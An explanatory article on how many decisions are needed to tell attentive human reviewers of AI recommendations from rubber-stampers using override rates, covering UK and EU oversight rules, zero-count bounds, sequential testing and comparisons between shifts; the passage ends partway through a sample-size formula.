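# Sample sizes needed to detect rubber-stamp human oversight from override rates

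## What an override rate measures and why overseers are judged by it

Many organisations that use an AI system to help make decisions have a person review its recommendations before they take effect. The reviewer either approves a recommendation or overrides it, which means rejecting or changing it, and software logs the choice. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of decisions reviewed. Managers and auditors often use it to judge whether a reviewer really checks the recommendations, partly because it is easy to compute from the log.

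A case study in *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes one such review queue in recruitment. A tool scores each job applicant red, amber or green, and the recruiting manager can open both the score and the applicant's answers. The manager has been trained to review every score, but in practice starts with the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, and that in law these are solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button each time.

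Rubber-stamping means approving AI outputs without checking them in a way that could have changed the decision. A manager who reads a red candidate's answers closely and then rejects the candidate has not rubber-stamped anything, but the log looks the same as if he had rejected the candidate without reading the answers. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement, is only one cause of rubber-stamping. A manager with 400 applications and one free afternoon may approve unread recommendations from a tool he doesn't trust. The bias is much older than current AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that researchers documented it well in aviation, and that it is hard to combat because technical, psychological, social and normative factors can all contribute to it.

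### The four outcomes of a review

Suppose the hiring tool makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 50 wrong. Each review ends in one of four ways.

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is wrong** | Error caught: 30 | Error missed: 20 |
| **AI output is correct** | Correct output overridden: 19 | Correct output approved: 931 |

The AI error rate (*e*) is the share of outputs under review that are wrong, here 5%. The detection rate (*d*) is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false override rate (*f*) is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides, here 19 out of 950, or 2%.

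The organisation's log shows only the column totals, 49 overrides and 951 approvals, not how the decisions divide between the rows. These totals give an override rate (*o*) of 4.9%. The detection rate matters most for oversight, but the override rate combines it with the other two rates (*o* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

Sorting decisions into rows afterwards, by whether the AI system was right, can be easy or close to impossible. If the system reads amounts off invoices, anyone can check them against the invoice. If it rejects a job applicant, it is hard to tell whether it was wrong, because nobody sees how that person would have done. Laux and Ruschemeier think the unbiased true outcome will be difficult, if not impossible, to identify for many oversight decisions. They consider this one of the main reasons it is hard to prove that automation bias occurred in a given case.

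A tester can get around this problem by adding a planted error, an output the tester knows is wrong, to the review queue. If the reviewer approves it, that is clearly a miss.

An observed override rate is also only an estimate, and a rough one when it comes from few decisions. If a reviewer overrides 5 outputs out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to about 11%. This is the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the count, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. Comparisons between reviewers or shifts also depend on power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when it exists. If a reviewer's override rate halves on night shifts, a test with 80% power will detect the drop four times in five. A test with 20% power will usually miss it, and the manager may be wrongly reassured.

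In the medical literature, a high override rate can be the warning sign. Prescribing software alerts a doctor to a problem, such as an interaction between two drugs, and researchers count an override when the doctor dismisses the alert and carries on. Overriding is the easiest response to these alerts, while approving is the easiest response in an approval queue, so carelessness raises the override rate in the hospital but lowers it in the hiring example. A clinical override rate of, say, 90% may mean that doctors dismiss alerts without reading them, or that most of the alerts are useless and the doctors are right to dismiss them. Override rates from clinical alerts are therefore not a benchmark for approval queues.

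### What the rules ask for

Data protection law gives organisations a strong reason to show that their reviewers actually review decisions. The original Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, as the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* explains for the British version. This restriction applies to an employer whose managers rubber-stamp automated decisions, but not to one whose managers review each case properly. Employers may therefore be tempted to use a log with some overrides in it as evidence of proper review.

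The UK has since loosened the restriction but kept the distinction between solely automated decisions and those with human involvement. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes how the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in effect from 5 February 2026, changing a general prohibition with narrow exceptions into permission with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

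The regulator's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), sets out what "meaningful" human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) requires. It says the reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome, have the authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. Reviewers should do this for every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human took part.

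In one of that draft's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful human involvement, even though the manager agreed with the system. So the legal test is whether a real review took place that could have changed the result, and a reviewer could in principle pass it without ever overriding the system.

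This guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the regulator finalises the update. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's report of 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists the guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice on the same subject is also forthcoming.

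An older statement from the regulator comes closest to treating agreement as a warning sign. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises advice that risk monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI system's outputs and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed them. Decisions by reviewers who meet both conditions may count as solely automated, but routine agreement alone is not a fault under this advice.

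The ICO's *Human review*, a set of controls for organisations that use AI, offers auditors more practical material. Under these controls, organisations should log each override with the reasons for it and keep reviewers' caseloads manageable. When they use human review to test a system for accuracy and bias, they should document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the tolerance for error. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which someone gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewers' input is meaningful. These exercises closely resemble the planted error, though the ICO lists them only as an option.

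The European Union's main text on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply it in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

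The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the wording of Article 14 but postponed the duties on high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in how the Act divides responsibility. The provider, which builds the system, must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, which uses the system and decides who reviews its outputs. Although the deployer must assign competent people, the provider's duty stops at enabling awareness, and a reviewer who is fully aware of automation bias can still approve everything in the queue.

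None of these texts sets a minimum override rate or specifies how many decisions an organisation must review before the rate counts as evidence. The ICO's controls come closest, with an instruction to document a sample size, but they let the organisation choose it.

### Two readings of a low rate

With no official threshold, people fall back on interpretation, and a low override rate invites two opposite ones.

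On the first reading, a low override rate means the system is good. A perfect reviewer overrides only mistakes, so if 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, the reviewer will override 1% of the outputs. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO advises that if reviewers regularly change automated decisions when people challenge them, the system may have performance problems. By similar reasoning, rare changes can point to a good system. However, the ICO is writing about contested decisions, and people mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong. An ordinary review queue isn't filtered this way, so its override rate isn't comparable to the rate for contested decisions.

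The second reading, that nobody is checking, is the worry behind the 2019 advice, and the ICO's findings in recruitment give it some support. Most of the employers it spoke to believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show how they prevented over-reliance when they received many applications.

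Survey results are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and the recruitment employers would presumably also have said, in good faith, that they check the outputs.

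The same override rate can fit both readings. Suppose one system is wrong 2% of the time and its reviewer catches every error, while another is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches one error in five. If neither reviewer overrides a correct output, both have an override rate of 2%, but the second reviewer approves 80 wrong outputs for every 1,000 reviewed. A vendor will tend to prefer the first reading and a sceptical auditor the second, and neither can tell from the rate alone which is correct.

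A high rate doesn't prove diligence either. It can come from a careful reviewer correcting a poor system's outputs, or from a reviewer rejecting correct ones. Reviewers who learn that the organisation wants a certain number of overrides can produce that number without reading more carefully.

### Checklists, experiments and the power to override

If override rates are ambiguous, an organisation needs another way to show that its oversight works. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches at opposite ends of a range. It reports no data of its own.

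The least demanding way to assess oversight is a checklist. An auditor turns Article 14 into items to tick, such as whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI outputs, has received training, and has a stop button. This is quick and resembles existing compliance work. But an organisation can tick every box while its reviewers catch no errors, and the authors warn that checklists risk "assuming compliance" without ensuring that oversight is effective. They also doubt that anyone could write an exhaustive list, since an auditor could go on to ask about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

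The other approach is empirical testing, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while testers measure whether they detect erroneous outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. This measures the detection rate and the false override rate directly. It requires people trained in experimental methods and often several studies, and results from one setting may not apply in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for example after a system update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. They say that almost any arrangement could currently pass as compliant because there are no concrete standards, and that an organisation can always justify its own after the fact.

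The override rate falls between a checklist and an experiment. It takes little more effort than a checklist and looks like a measurement, which probably explains much of its appeal. Unlike an experimenter, however, someone reading an override log usually does not know which outputs were wrong.

Green (2022) raises a more basic objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which compares what 41 policy documents expect of human overseers with the research on how people use algorithmic advice. The documents, which include 23 proposed or enacted laws, prescribe or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Green finds that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies give them. If so, giving a reviewer the power to override does not by itself improve outcomes. It may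 make them worse, because having a human reviewer gives agencies a false sense of security about adopting a faulty tool and lets them blame junior staff for its errors.

European data protection officials have since taken a similar position. TechDispatch's *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. It calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on results. That is a stricter test than the one in the British draft, which is mainly about how the review is done. A reviewer who studies every file carefully and still misses most of the errors might meet the ICO's criteria but would fail this test.

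Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies rather than have them drop human oversight and rely on the algorithm alone. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and then get approval through public review. Green writes about government, but much of his argument also applies to private employers and banks. An override rate from a live system could not meet this burden on its own, because it is available only after the agency has adopted the tool, and it measures how often reviewers disagreed with the system without showing how often they were right to.

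## What zero overrides can and cannot show

If an operator overrides nothing in several thousand decisions, it is often fair to conclude that they are rubber-stamping. After only fifty decisions that conclusion is usually not justified, because a careful reviewer may have met no errors to override. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write, defend and test software, says an operator "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says" if they never override a machine with a measured error rate above zero.

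### The chance of an empty log

The override rate depends on the AI error rate (*e*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false override rate (*f*). In any one decision the chance of a correct override is *ed* and the chance of a mistaken one is (1 − *e*)*f*, and the two add up to the override rate:

*o* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The chance that the reviewer approves the output is therefore 1 − *o*. If the decisions are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next, the chance of *n* approvals in a row is (1 − *o*) multiplied by itself *n* times:

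P(no overrides in *n* decisions) = (1 − *o*)^*n*

Suppose a tool gets 1% of its outputs wrong, and an attentive reviewer catches 80% of the errors and never overrides a correct output. The expected override rate is 0.8%, so about 67% of such reviewers (0.992^50) would record no overrides in 50 decisions. Most of them would have had nothing to catch, because the tool makes no errors in about 61% of batches of 50. In another 6% of batches, the tool makes at least one error and the reviewer misses every one.

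### The rule of three

An auditor usually has the opposite problem. The log is empty, the override rate behind it is unknown, and the auditor wants to know how high that rate could be. The usual method is to find the rate at which an empty log would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *o*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving gives

*o* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no overrides would be less than 5%.

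Taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *o*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *o*) is close to −*o* when *o* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is why it is called the rule of three.

| Decisions with no overrides | Exact upper bound on *o* | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

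The shortcut always comes out a little high, and beyond about 30 decisions the difference hardly matters.

The rule comes from medicine, where doctors often report that no patient in a small series suffered a complication. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulators now require it for side effects that were not observed in a trial. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" (1983) made the rule well known, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) calls the article seminal. In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues were still reminding surgeons, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, to apply the rule to reported complication rates of zero.

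Zero overrides in 50 decisions is compatible with any override rate from zero to 5.8%. That range includes the attentive reviewer above, who overrides 0.8% of outputs, a reviewer who overrides 5%, and a reviewer who approves every output without reading it.

Statistical software may give a different figure for the same log. A standard 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, but with a count of zero there is nothing to leave out at the bottom, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains. For zero in 50, its upper end is 7.1%. An auditor who wants a different confidence level can replace the 0.05 in the exact formula. At 99% confidence, the bound for zero in 50 is 8.8%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this flexibility for small medical studies.

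The override rate depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often reviewers catch its errors, so a bound on the override rate is not a bound on the error rate. If reviewers checked 50 outputs and corrected none, the upper bound on the override rate is 5.8%, but that doesn't show that the tool is wrong less than 6% of the time. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the tool could be wrong up to 7.3% of the time (5.8% divided by 0.8). If they catch 10%, it could be wrong up to 58% of the time, and if they catch none, the log sets no limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" claim to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The auditor of a review queue doesn't yet know how thoroughly reviewers looked, because that is what the audit is meant to find out.

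The override count must also be exactly zero before any rounding. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about the safety results that AI developers publish, where a 0% reported without a denominator or rounding convention does not establish a count of zero. A management dashboard that rounds to whole percentages will display 0% for 4 overrides in 1,000 decisions, which is half the attentive reviewer's rate.

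### How many decisions before zero is surprising

The same equation gives the number of decisions at which an attentive reviewer's log would be empty less than 5% of the time:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *o*), rounded up

The answer depends heavily on how good the AI system is. In the table, the reviewer stays the same (*d* = 80%, *f* = 0) and only the AI system changes.

| AI error rate (*e*) | Override rate (*o*) | Chance of no overrides in 50 decisions | Decisions needed before zero has under 5% probability |
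|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1.5% | 36 |
| 5% | 4% | 13% | 74 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 67% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 96% | 3,744 |

If a tool errs often, a week of approvals without an override can be enough to raise a reasonable suspicion of rubber-stamping. If it errs once in a thousand outputs, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would need about 75 working days to make the required number of decisions. A better reviewer shortens the wait only to a limited extent. At an error rate of 1%, someone who catches half the errors needs 598 decisions, and someone who catches every error still needs 299.

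False overrides reduce the number of decisions needed without giving better evidence that the reviewer catches errors. If the reviewer in the 1% row also rejects 1% of correct outputs, the override rate rises to about 1.8% and the requirement falls from 373 decisions to 166, but more than half of the overrides are mistakes.

All these figures assume that decisions are independent, which is often untrue in a real queue. A tool that misreads one supplier's invoice layout will misread all of that supplier's invoices, so its errors come in clumps with long clean stretches between them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) addresses the same problem in safety tests of AI models, where many test prompts are variants of a few templates. The standard correction divides the sample size by a "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average group size and *ρ* measures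 how alike the items in a group are. With groups of ten and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 373 decisions then carry roughly as much information as 196 independent ones, and an attentive reviewer has about a 21% chance of recording no overrides, instead of 5%. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula gives only an approximation, but clumping always makes a zero more likely, so the figures in the table are minimums.

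### Comparing the attentive reviewer with the absent one

A small probability of zero overrides under one explanation means little unless it is compared with the probability under another. The simplest alternative to an attentive reviewer is a reviewer who never overrides anything, for whom the probability of an empty override log is 1. Dividing the two probabilities gives a likelihood ratio, the factor by which the evidence should change the odds between the explanations.

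After 50 approvals the ratio is 1 / 0.67, or about 1.5. It rises to 2.2 after 100, 5 after 200 and 20 after 373. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should put the chance of rubber-stamping at 60% after 50 approvals without an override and at 95% after 373. If they had initially thought that only one reviewer in ten rubber-stamps, the figures would be 14% and 69%. Crossing the 5% line in the earlier table therefore doesn't make an auditor 95% sure that nobody is checking. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) similarly warns that the exact bound describes how a procedure performs over repeated audits, not how probable any particular rate is.

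Statisticians disagree about whether to use prior beliefs when interpreting override counts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that they are especially valuable when the count is zero, partly because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. It recommends being "candid" about existing knowledge rather than conservative. For an auditor, that knowledge could include whether a reviewer caught errors last month or how many files they had to clear each day. But an auditor who already suspects a reviewer will need less evidence to conclude that they are rubber-stamping, so the auditor should write down the prior before opening the log.

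The strength of evidence required also depends on the action it would be used to justify. Kaur sets the threshold for a safety test by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of an unnecessary delay, and the same reasoning works here. A ratio of 1.5 may justify asking a colleague to reread ten files, but it could not justify a disciplinary hearing.

Kaur's main result is that finding no events in a fixed number of trials provides less information as the event becomes rarer. In one of the paper's examples, 520 clean results multiply the odds that a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, rather than once in 2,000, by 0.77, which is a small change. An empty override log therefore provides less evidence about the reviewer as the AI system improves, because good and bad reviewers alike will mostly approve its output.

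A reviewer who never overrides anything is the easiest kind to identify. A more realistic rubber-stamper skims and catches perhaps 10% of errors. With a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, the skimmer's override rate is 0.1%, so 373 decisions include no overrides 69% of the time. A rule that flags anyone with no overrides in 373 decisions would miss nearly a third of skimmers. It takes 592 decisions to distinguish a skimmer (*d* = 10%) from an attentive reviewer (*d* = 80%) with at least 80% power while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of attentive reviewers. The rule then flags anyone with one override or none. Because overrides come in whole numbers, its actual power is 88%, and no smaller fixed sample reaches 80%.

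A single override can outweigh a long run of approvals. Between these two reviewers, no overrides in 50 decisions favours the skimmer by a factor of 1.4, while one override in 50 favours the attentive reviewer by a factor of 5.7. A single override is weaker evidence of attentiveness in a longer log. One in 373 decisions slightly favours the skimmer, because an attentive reviewer would be expected to make about three.

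### The zero mortality paradox

Surgery provides real data on how much people can infer from a count of zero. Patients may reasonably prefer a hospital where nobody has died from the operation they need. In *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, Dimick and Welch (2008) tested whether such hospitals had lower mortality afterwards, using national data from Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people, on five operations with death rates above 4%. For each operation, they identified the hospitals with no deaths in hospital or within 30 days from 1997 to 1999, and compared their mortality in 2000 with that of all other hospitals.

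| Operation | Mortality in 2000, hospitals with no earlier deaths | Mortality in 2000, other hospitals | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm repair | 6.3% | 5.8% | 1.09 (0.92 to 1.29) |
| Removal of part of a lung for cancer | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.96 (0.80 to 1.15) |
| Removal of colon cancer | 6.0% | 6.6% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Coronary artery bypass | 4.0% | 5.0% | 0.81 (0.61 to 1.04) |
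| Removal of pancreatic cancer | 11.2% | 8.7% | 1.29 (1.04 to 1.59) |

A relative risk of 1 means no difference. For four of the operations, the interval includes 1, so the study could not establish that hospitals with perfect records did better than the rest. For pancreatic cancer, they did clearly worse.

The likely explanation is caseload. MDedge, a medical news service, reported from a conference talk by Dimick that hospitals with zero mortality had treated fewer patients. If 6% of patients die on average, a hospital that operates on ten people in three years has a 54% chance of no deaths, while one that operates on fifty has a chance below 5%. Selecting hospitals with no deaths therefore mostly selects those with few patients. In pancreatic surgery, fewer cases may also mean less practice, which would explain why the zero-mortality hospitals did worse.

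In an earlier study, Dimick and colleagues calculated how many cases a hospital would need before its death rate could reveal poor quality. The minimum for coronary bypass was 219, and 90% of the hospitals performing that operation reached it. Few patients die from hip replacement, so the minimum was 2,668, and fewer than 1% of hospitals had that many cases. For aneurysm repair, 8% of hospitals were above the minimum.

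A manager who ranks reviewers by override rate after a month will find part-timers and new starters clustered at zero because, like the small hospitals, they have handled few cases. The parallel is imperfect, since a death is recorded whether or not the surgeon is attentive, while an override is recorded only if the reviewer acts. Patients also took zero deaths as good news, whereas a manager may take zero overrides as bad.

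### Watching a growing run of approvals

Most organisations watch a log that grows every day, which is harder to assess than a fixed batch because they must decide when a run of approvals has gone on too long. The standard method is the sequential test from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), which keeps a running likelihood ratio and stops once the ratio is high or low enough to support a conclusion.

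To distinguish the attentive reviewer (*o* = 0.8%) from the skimmer (*o* = 0.1%), the test starts with a score of 1. Each approval is slightly more likely from the skimmer, so it multiplies the score by 0.999 / 0.992, or about 1.007. Each override is eight times as likely from the attentive reviewer, so it divides the score by 8. The organisation chooses its error rates, say a 5% chance of flagging an attentive reviewer and a 20% chance of clearing a skimmer, and Wald's formulas turn these into two limits. The test flags the reviewer when the score reaches 16 (0.80 / 0.05) and clears the reviewer when the score drops to 0.21 (0.20 / 0.95).

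A reviewer who never overrides anything reaches a score of 16, which triggers the flag, after 395 approvals. An override among the first 75 decisions immediately ends the test in the reviewer's favour. If the first override comes after 200 approvals, the score falls from about 4.1 to 0.5, and the reviewer would need roughly 490 more approvals in a row to trigger the flag.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with the same power. In this example it takes roughly 200 decisions to finish with an attentive reviewer and 450 with a skimmer, compared with 592 for the fixed batch. Those savings come from logs that contain some overrides. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which concerns safety tests for AI agents, proves that when the true rate is zero, no valid stopping rule can on average save more than a handful of observations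 compared with the best fixed count. For example, Wald's test needs 395 approvals to flag a reviewer who never overrides anything, while a simple count needs 373.

Many managers will skip the formal test and look at the log from time to time. This causes false alarms, because every look is another chance for an unlucky run to cross the threshold. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports one scenario, worked out by the statistician that year, in which testing accumulating data ten times raised the false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to nearly 20%. Tightening the threshold at each look to 1.07% brought the overall rate back to 5%. McPherson also insisted that researchers fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. He had already worked with Armitage and Rowe to calculate exact results for yes-or-no data, the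 form an override log takes.

The problem can be worse for an override log than ten looks suggest. The figure of 373 decisions applies only to a count that starts at a point chosen beforehand. If a manager instead raises the alarm whenever the most recent 373 decisions are all approvals, an attentive reviewer has a 29% chance of setting it off within 1,000 decisions. On average, this happens after about 2,400 decisions, or less than ten weeks at 50 decisions a day. A dashboard that highlights each reviewer's longest run without an override will therefore eventually flag every reviewer, including attentive ones.

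*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines a stricter version, in which the rule fires only if no event occurs in a preset number of trials, counted from the first. To conclude that a rate is below 1%, the rule requires 299 trials without an event. This limits false alarms, but if the true rate is 0.5%, the rule fires only 22% of the time. The paper also cautions against treating an observed rate of zero as proof that the true rate is zero.

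Restarting a formal sequential test also increases the overall risk of a false flag. If an organisation restarts Wald's test each time a reviewer passes, that reviewer has a roughly 5% chance of being falsely flagged in every round.

### Why more decisions do not settle it

So far the problem has been too little data. A large organisation can collect enough in a week to estimate its override rate very precisely, but it still will not know from that rate whether its reviewers catch errors.

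The probability of any particular log with *k* overrides among *n* decisions is *o*^*k* × (1 − *o*)^(*n* − *k*). The error rate, the detection rate and the false override rate affect this probability only through the override rate, *o*. Any given log is therefore equally likely under two explanations that produce the same override rate, and the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, however many decisions the log contains. In statistical terms, the detection rate is not identifiable from such data.

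If a company has recorded 800 overrides in 100,000 decisions, the 95% interval for its override rate is narrow, from about 0.75% to 0.86%. Each row below would produce 800 overrides on average.

| AI error rate (*e*) | Detection rate (*d*) | False override rate (*f*) | Errors approved per 100,000 decisions | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 80% | 0 | 200 | 0 |
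| 8% | 10% | 0 | 7,200 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 992 | 792 |

The reviewer in the second row is attentive. In the third row, the tool makes eight times as many errors and the reviewer catches one in ten, so 36 times as many errors get through. Both rows have the same expected override rate, so logging more decisions cannot distinguish them.

Zero overrides can be evidence of rubber-stamping when the tool's error rate is known independently. Suppose a reviewer has approved 5,000 outputs in a row, which puts the override rate below 0.06%. If an independent check has established that the tool is wrong at least 1% of the time, the reviewer must be catching fewer than 6% of its errors, which is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. Without such a check, the tool may simply be very good. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, which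 is possible only if someone has measured it. The paper also recommends planting known faults, which tests the reviewer directly. If the reviewer approves one planted error, the odds shift by a factor of 5 towards a reviewer who never overrides and away from one who catches 80% of errors. At a 1% error rate, it takes about 200 ordinary approvals to shift the odds as much.

### What happens when the rate becomes a target

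The last row of the table describes a reviewer who reads nothing and overrides 0.8% of outputs at random. This reviewer is as likely to override a correct output as a mistake, so the detection rate and the false override rate are both 0.8%. The log looks just like the attentive reviewer's, but this reviewer lets through 99% of the errors and rejects nearly 800 correct outputs.

Few people would do this spontaneously, but they might if their employer set a minimum override rate. *Overreliance on AI*, guidance from the non-profit ThinkTech, suggests that a rate consistently below 5% may indicate rubber-stamping where some disagreement is expected. It adds that a low rate may also mean the AI is very accurate, and advises comparing the rate with a baseline from early deployment, when reviewers were more vigilant. That baseline is useful only if the AI system has stayed the same. If the vendor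 has since fixed the tool's worst faults, the override rate should have fallen however closely reviewers are reading.

A 5% line does little harm as a prompt for further questions, but as a target it would penalise good reviewers. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, a flawless reviewer overrides 1% of its outputs and misses the target. The attentive reviewer, who catches 80 of the 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, would have to reject 420 correct outputs to reach the required 500 overrides. Someone who overrides every twentieth output without looking would meet the target but catch about 5 of the errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations check rejection and correction rates, but says that a high correction rate is not necessarily desirable and that organisations must also review individual cases.

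Even careful reviewers' recorded changes can be a poor guide to what they noticed. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and the researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts expressed low agreement with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct outputs, so they could often tell the difference. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17% of cases) as when it was wrong (21%). Revising one's own rating is not the same as overriding the AI, but the revision rates alone would have suggested that the experts could hardly distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones.

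Recording why a reviewer overrode a recommendation helps to separate real catches from lucky ones. A generally suspicious overseer will reject some wrong outputs by accident, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, counts a rejected error as a "right-reason hit" only if the overseer named the criterion that the recommendation had violated. The ICO already wants organisations to log the reasons for overrides, and an auditor could apply the same test to them, but a log with no overrides contains no reasons to test.

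## How many decisions a comparison between reviewers, shifts or workloads needs

An organisation's overall override rate can look healthy even when one shift has almost stopped catching errors. Suppose an AI system gets 5% of its outputs wrong by day and by night, reviewers never override a correct output, and the day shift handles four times as many decisions as the night shift.

| | Decisions | AI errors | Overrides | Override rate | Detection rate |
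|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8,000 | 400 | 320 | 4% | 80% |
| Night | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 1% | 20% |
| Both | 10,000 | 500 | 340 | 3.4% | 68% |

A manager who looks only at the total sees 340 overrides in 10,000 decisions, or 3.4%. If the night reviewers had matched the day reviewers, the rate would have been 4%. The manager could easily attribute that difference of 0.6 percentage points to the AI system making fewer errors that month. But the night shift let through 80 errors, as many as the day shift did in four times as many decisions.

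The 3.4% rate counts every decision equally, so it mostly reflects the busy day shift. Averaging the two shifts' rates instead gives 2.5% from the same log. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, found a similar ambiguity in a study of software developers by the research organisation METR. Across the same 246 tasks, AI tools slowed the developers down by 19% or 24%, depending on which average the analyst takes. Lijo concludes that a headline figure has to be labelled with the summary used to calculate it, and an override rate on a dashboard needs the same label.

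Splitting the log by shift exposes the failure. But each part contains fewer decisions than the whole log, and a comparison has to allow for chance variation in both parts.

### Comparing two shifts

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for heart surgeons, give a standard formula for the number of observations needed in each of two equal groups:

*n* = [*z*₁ √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

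Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two override rates and *p̄* is their average. The value *z*₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value *z*₂ sets the power and is 0.84 for 80% power.

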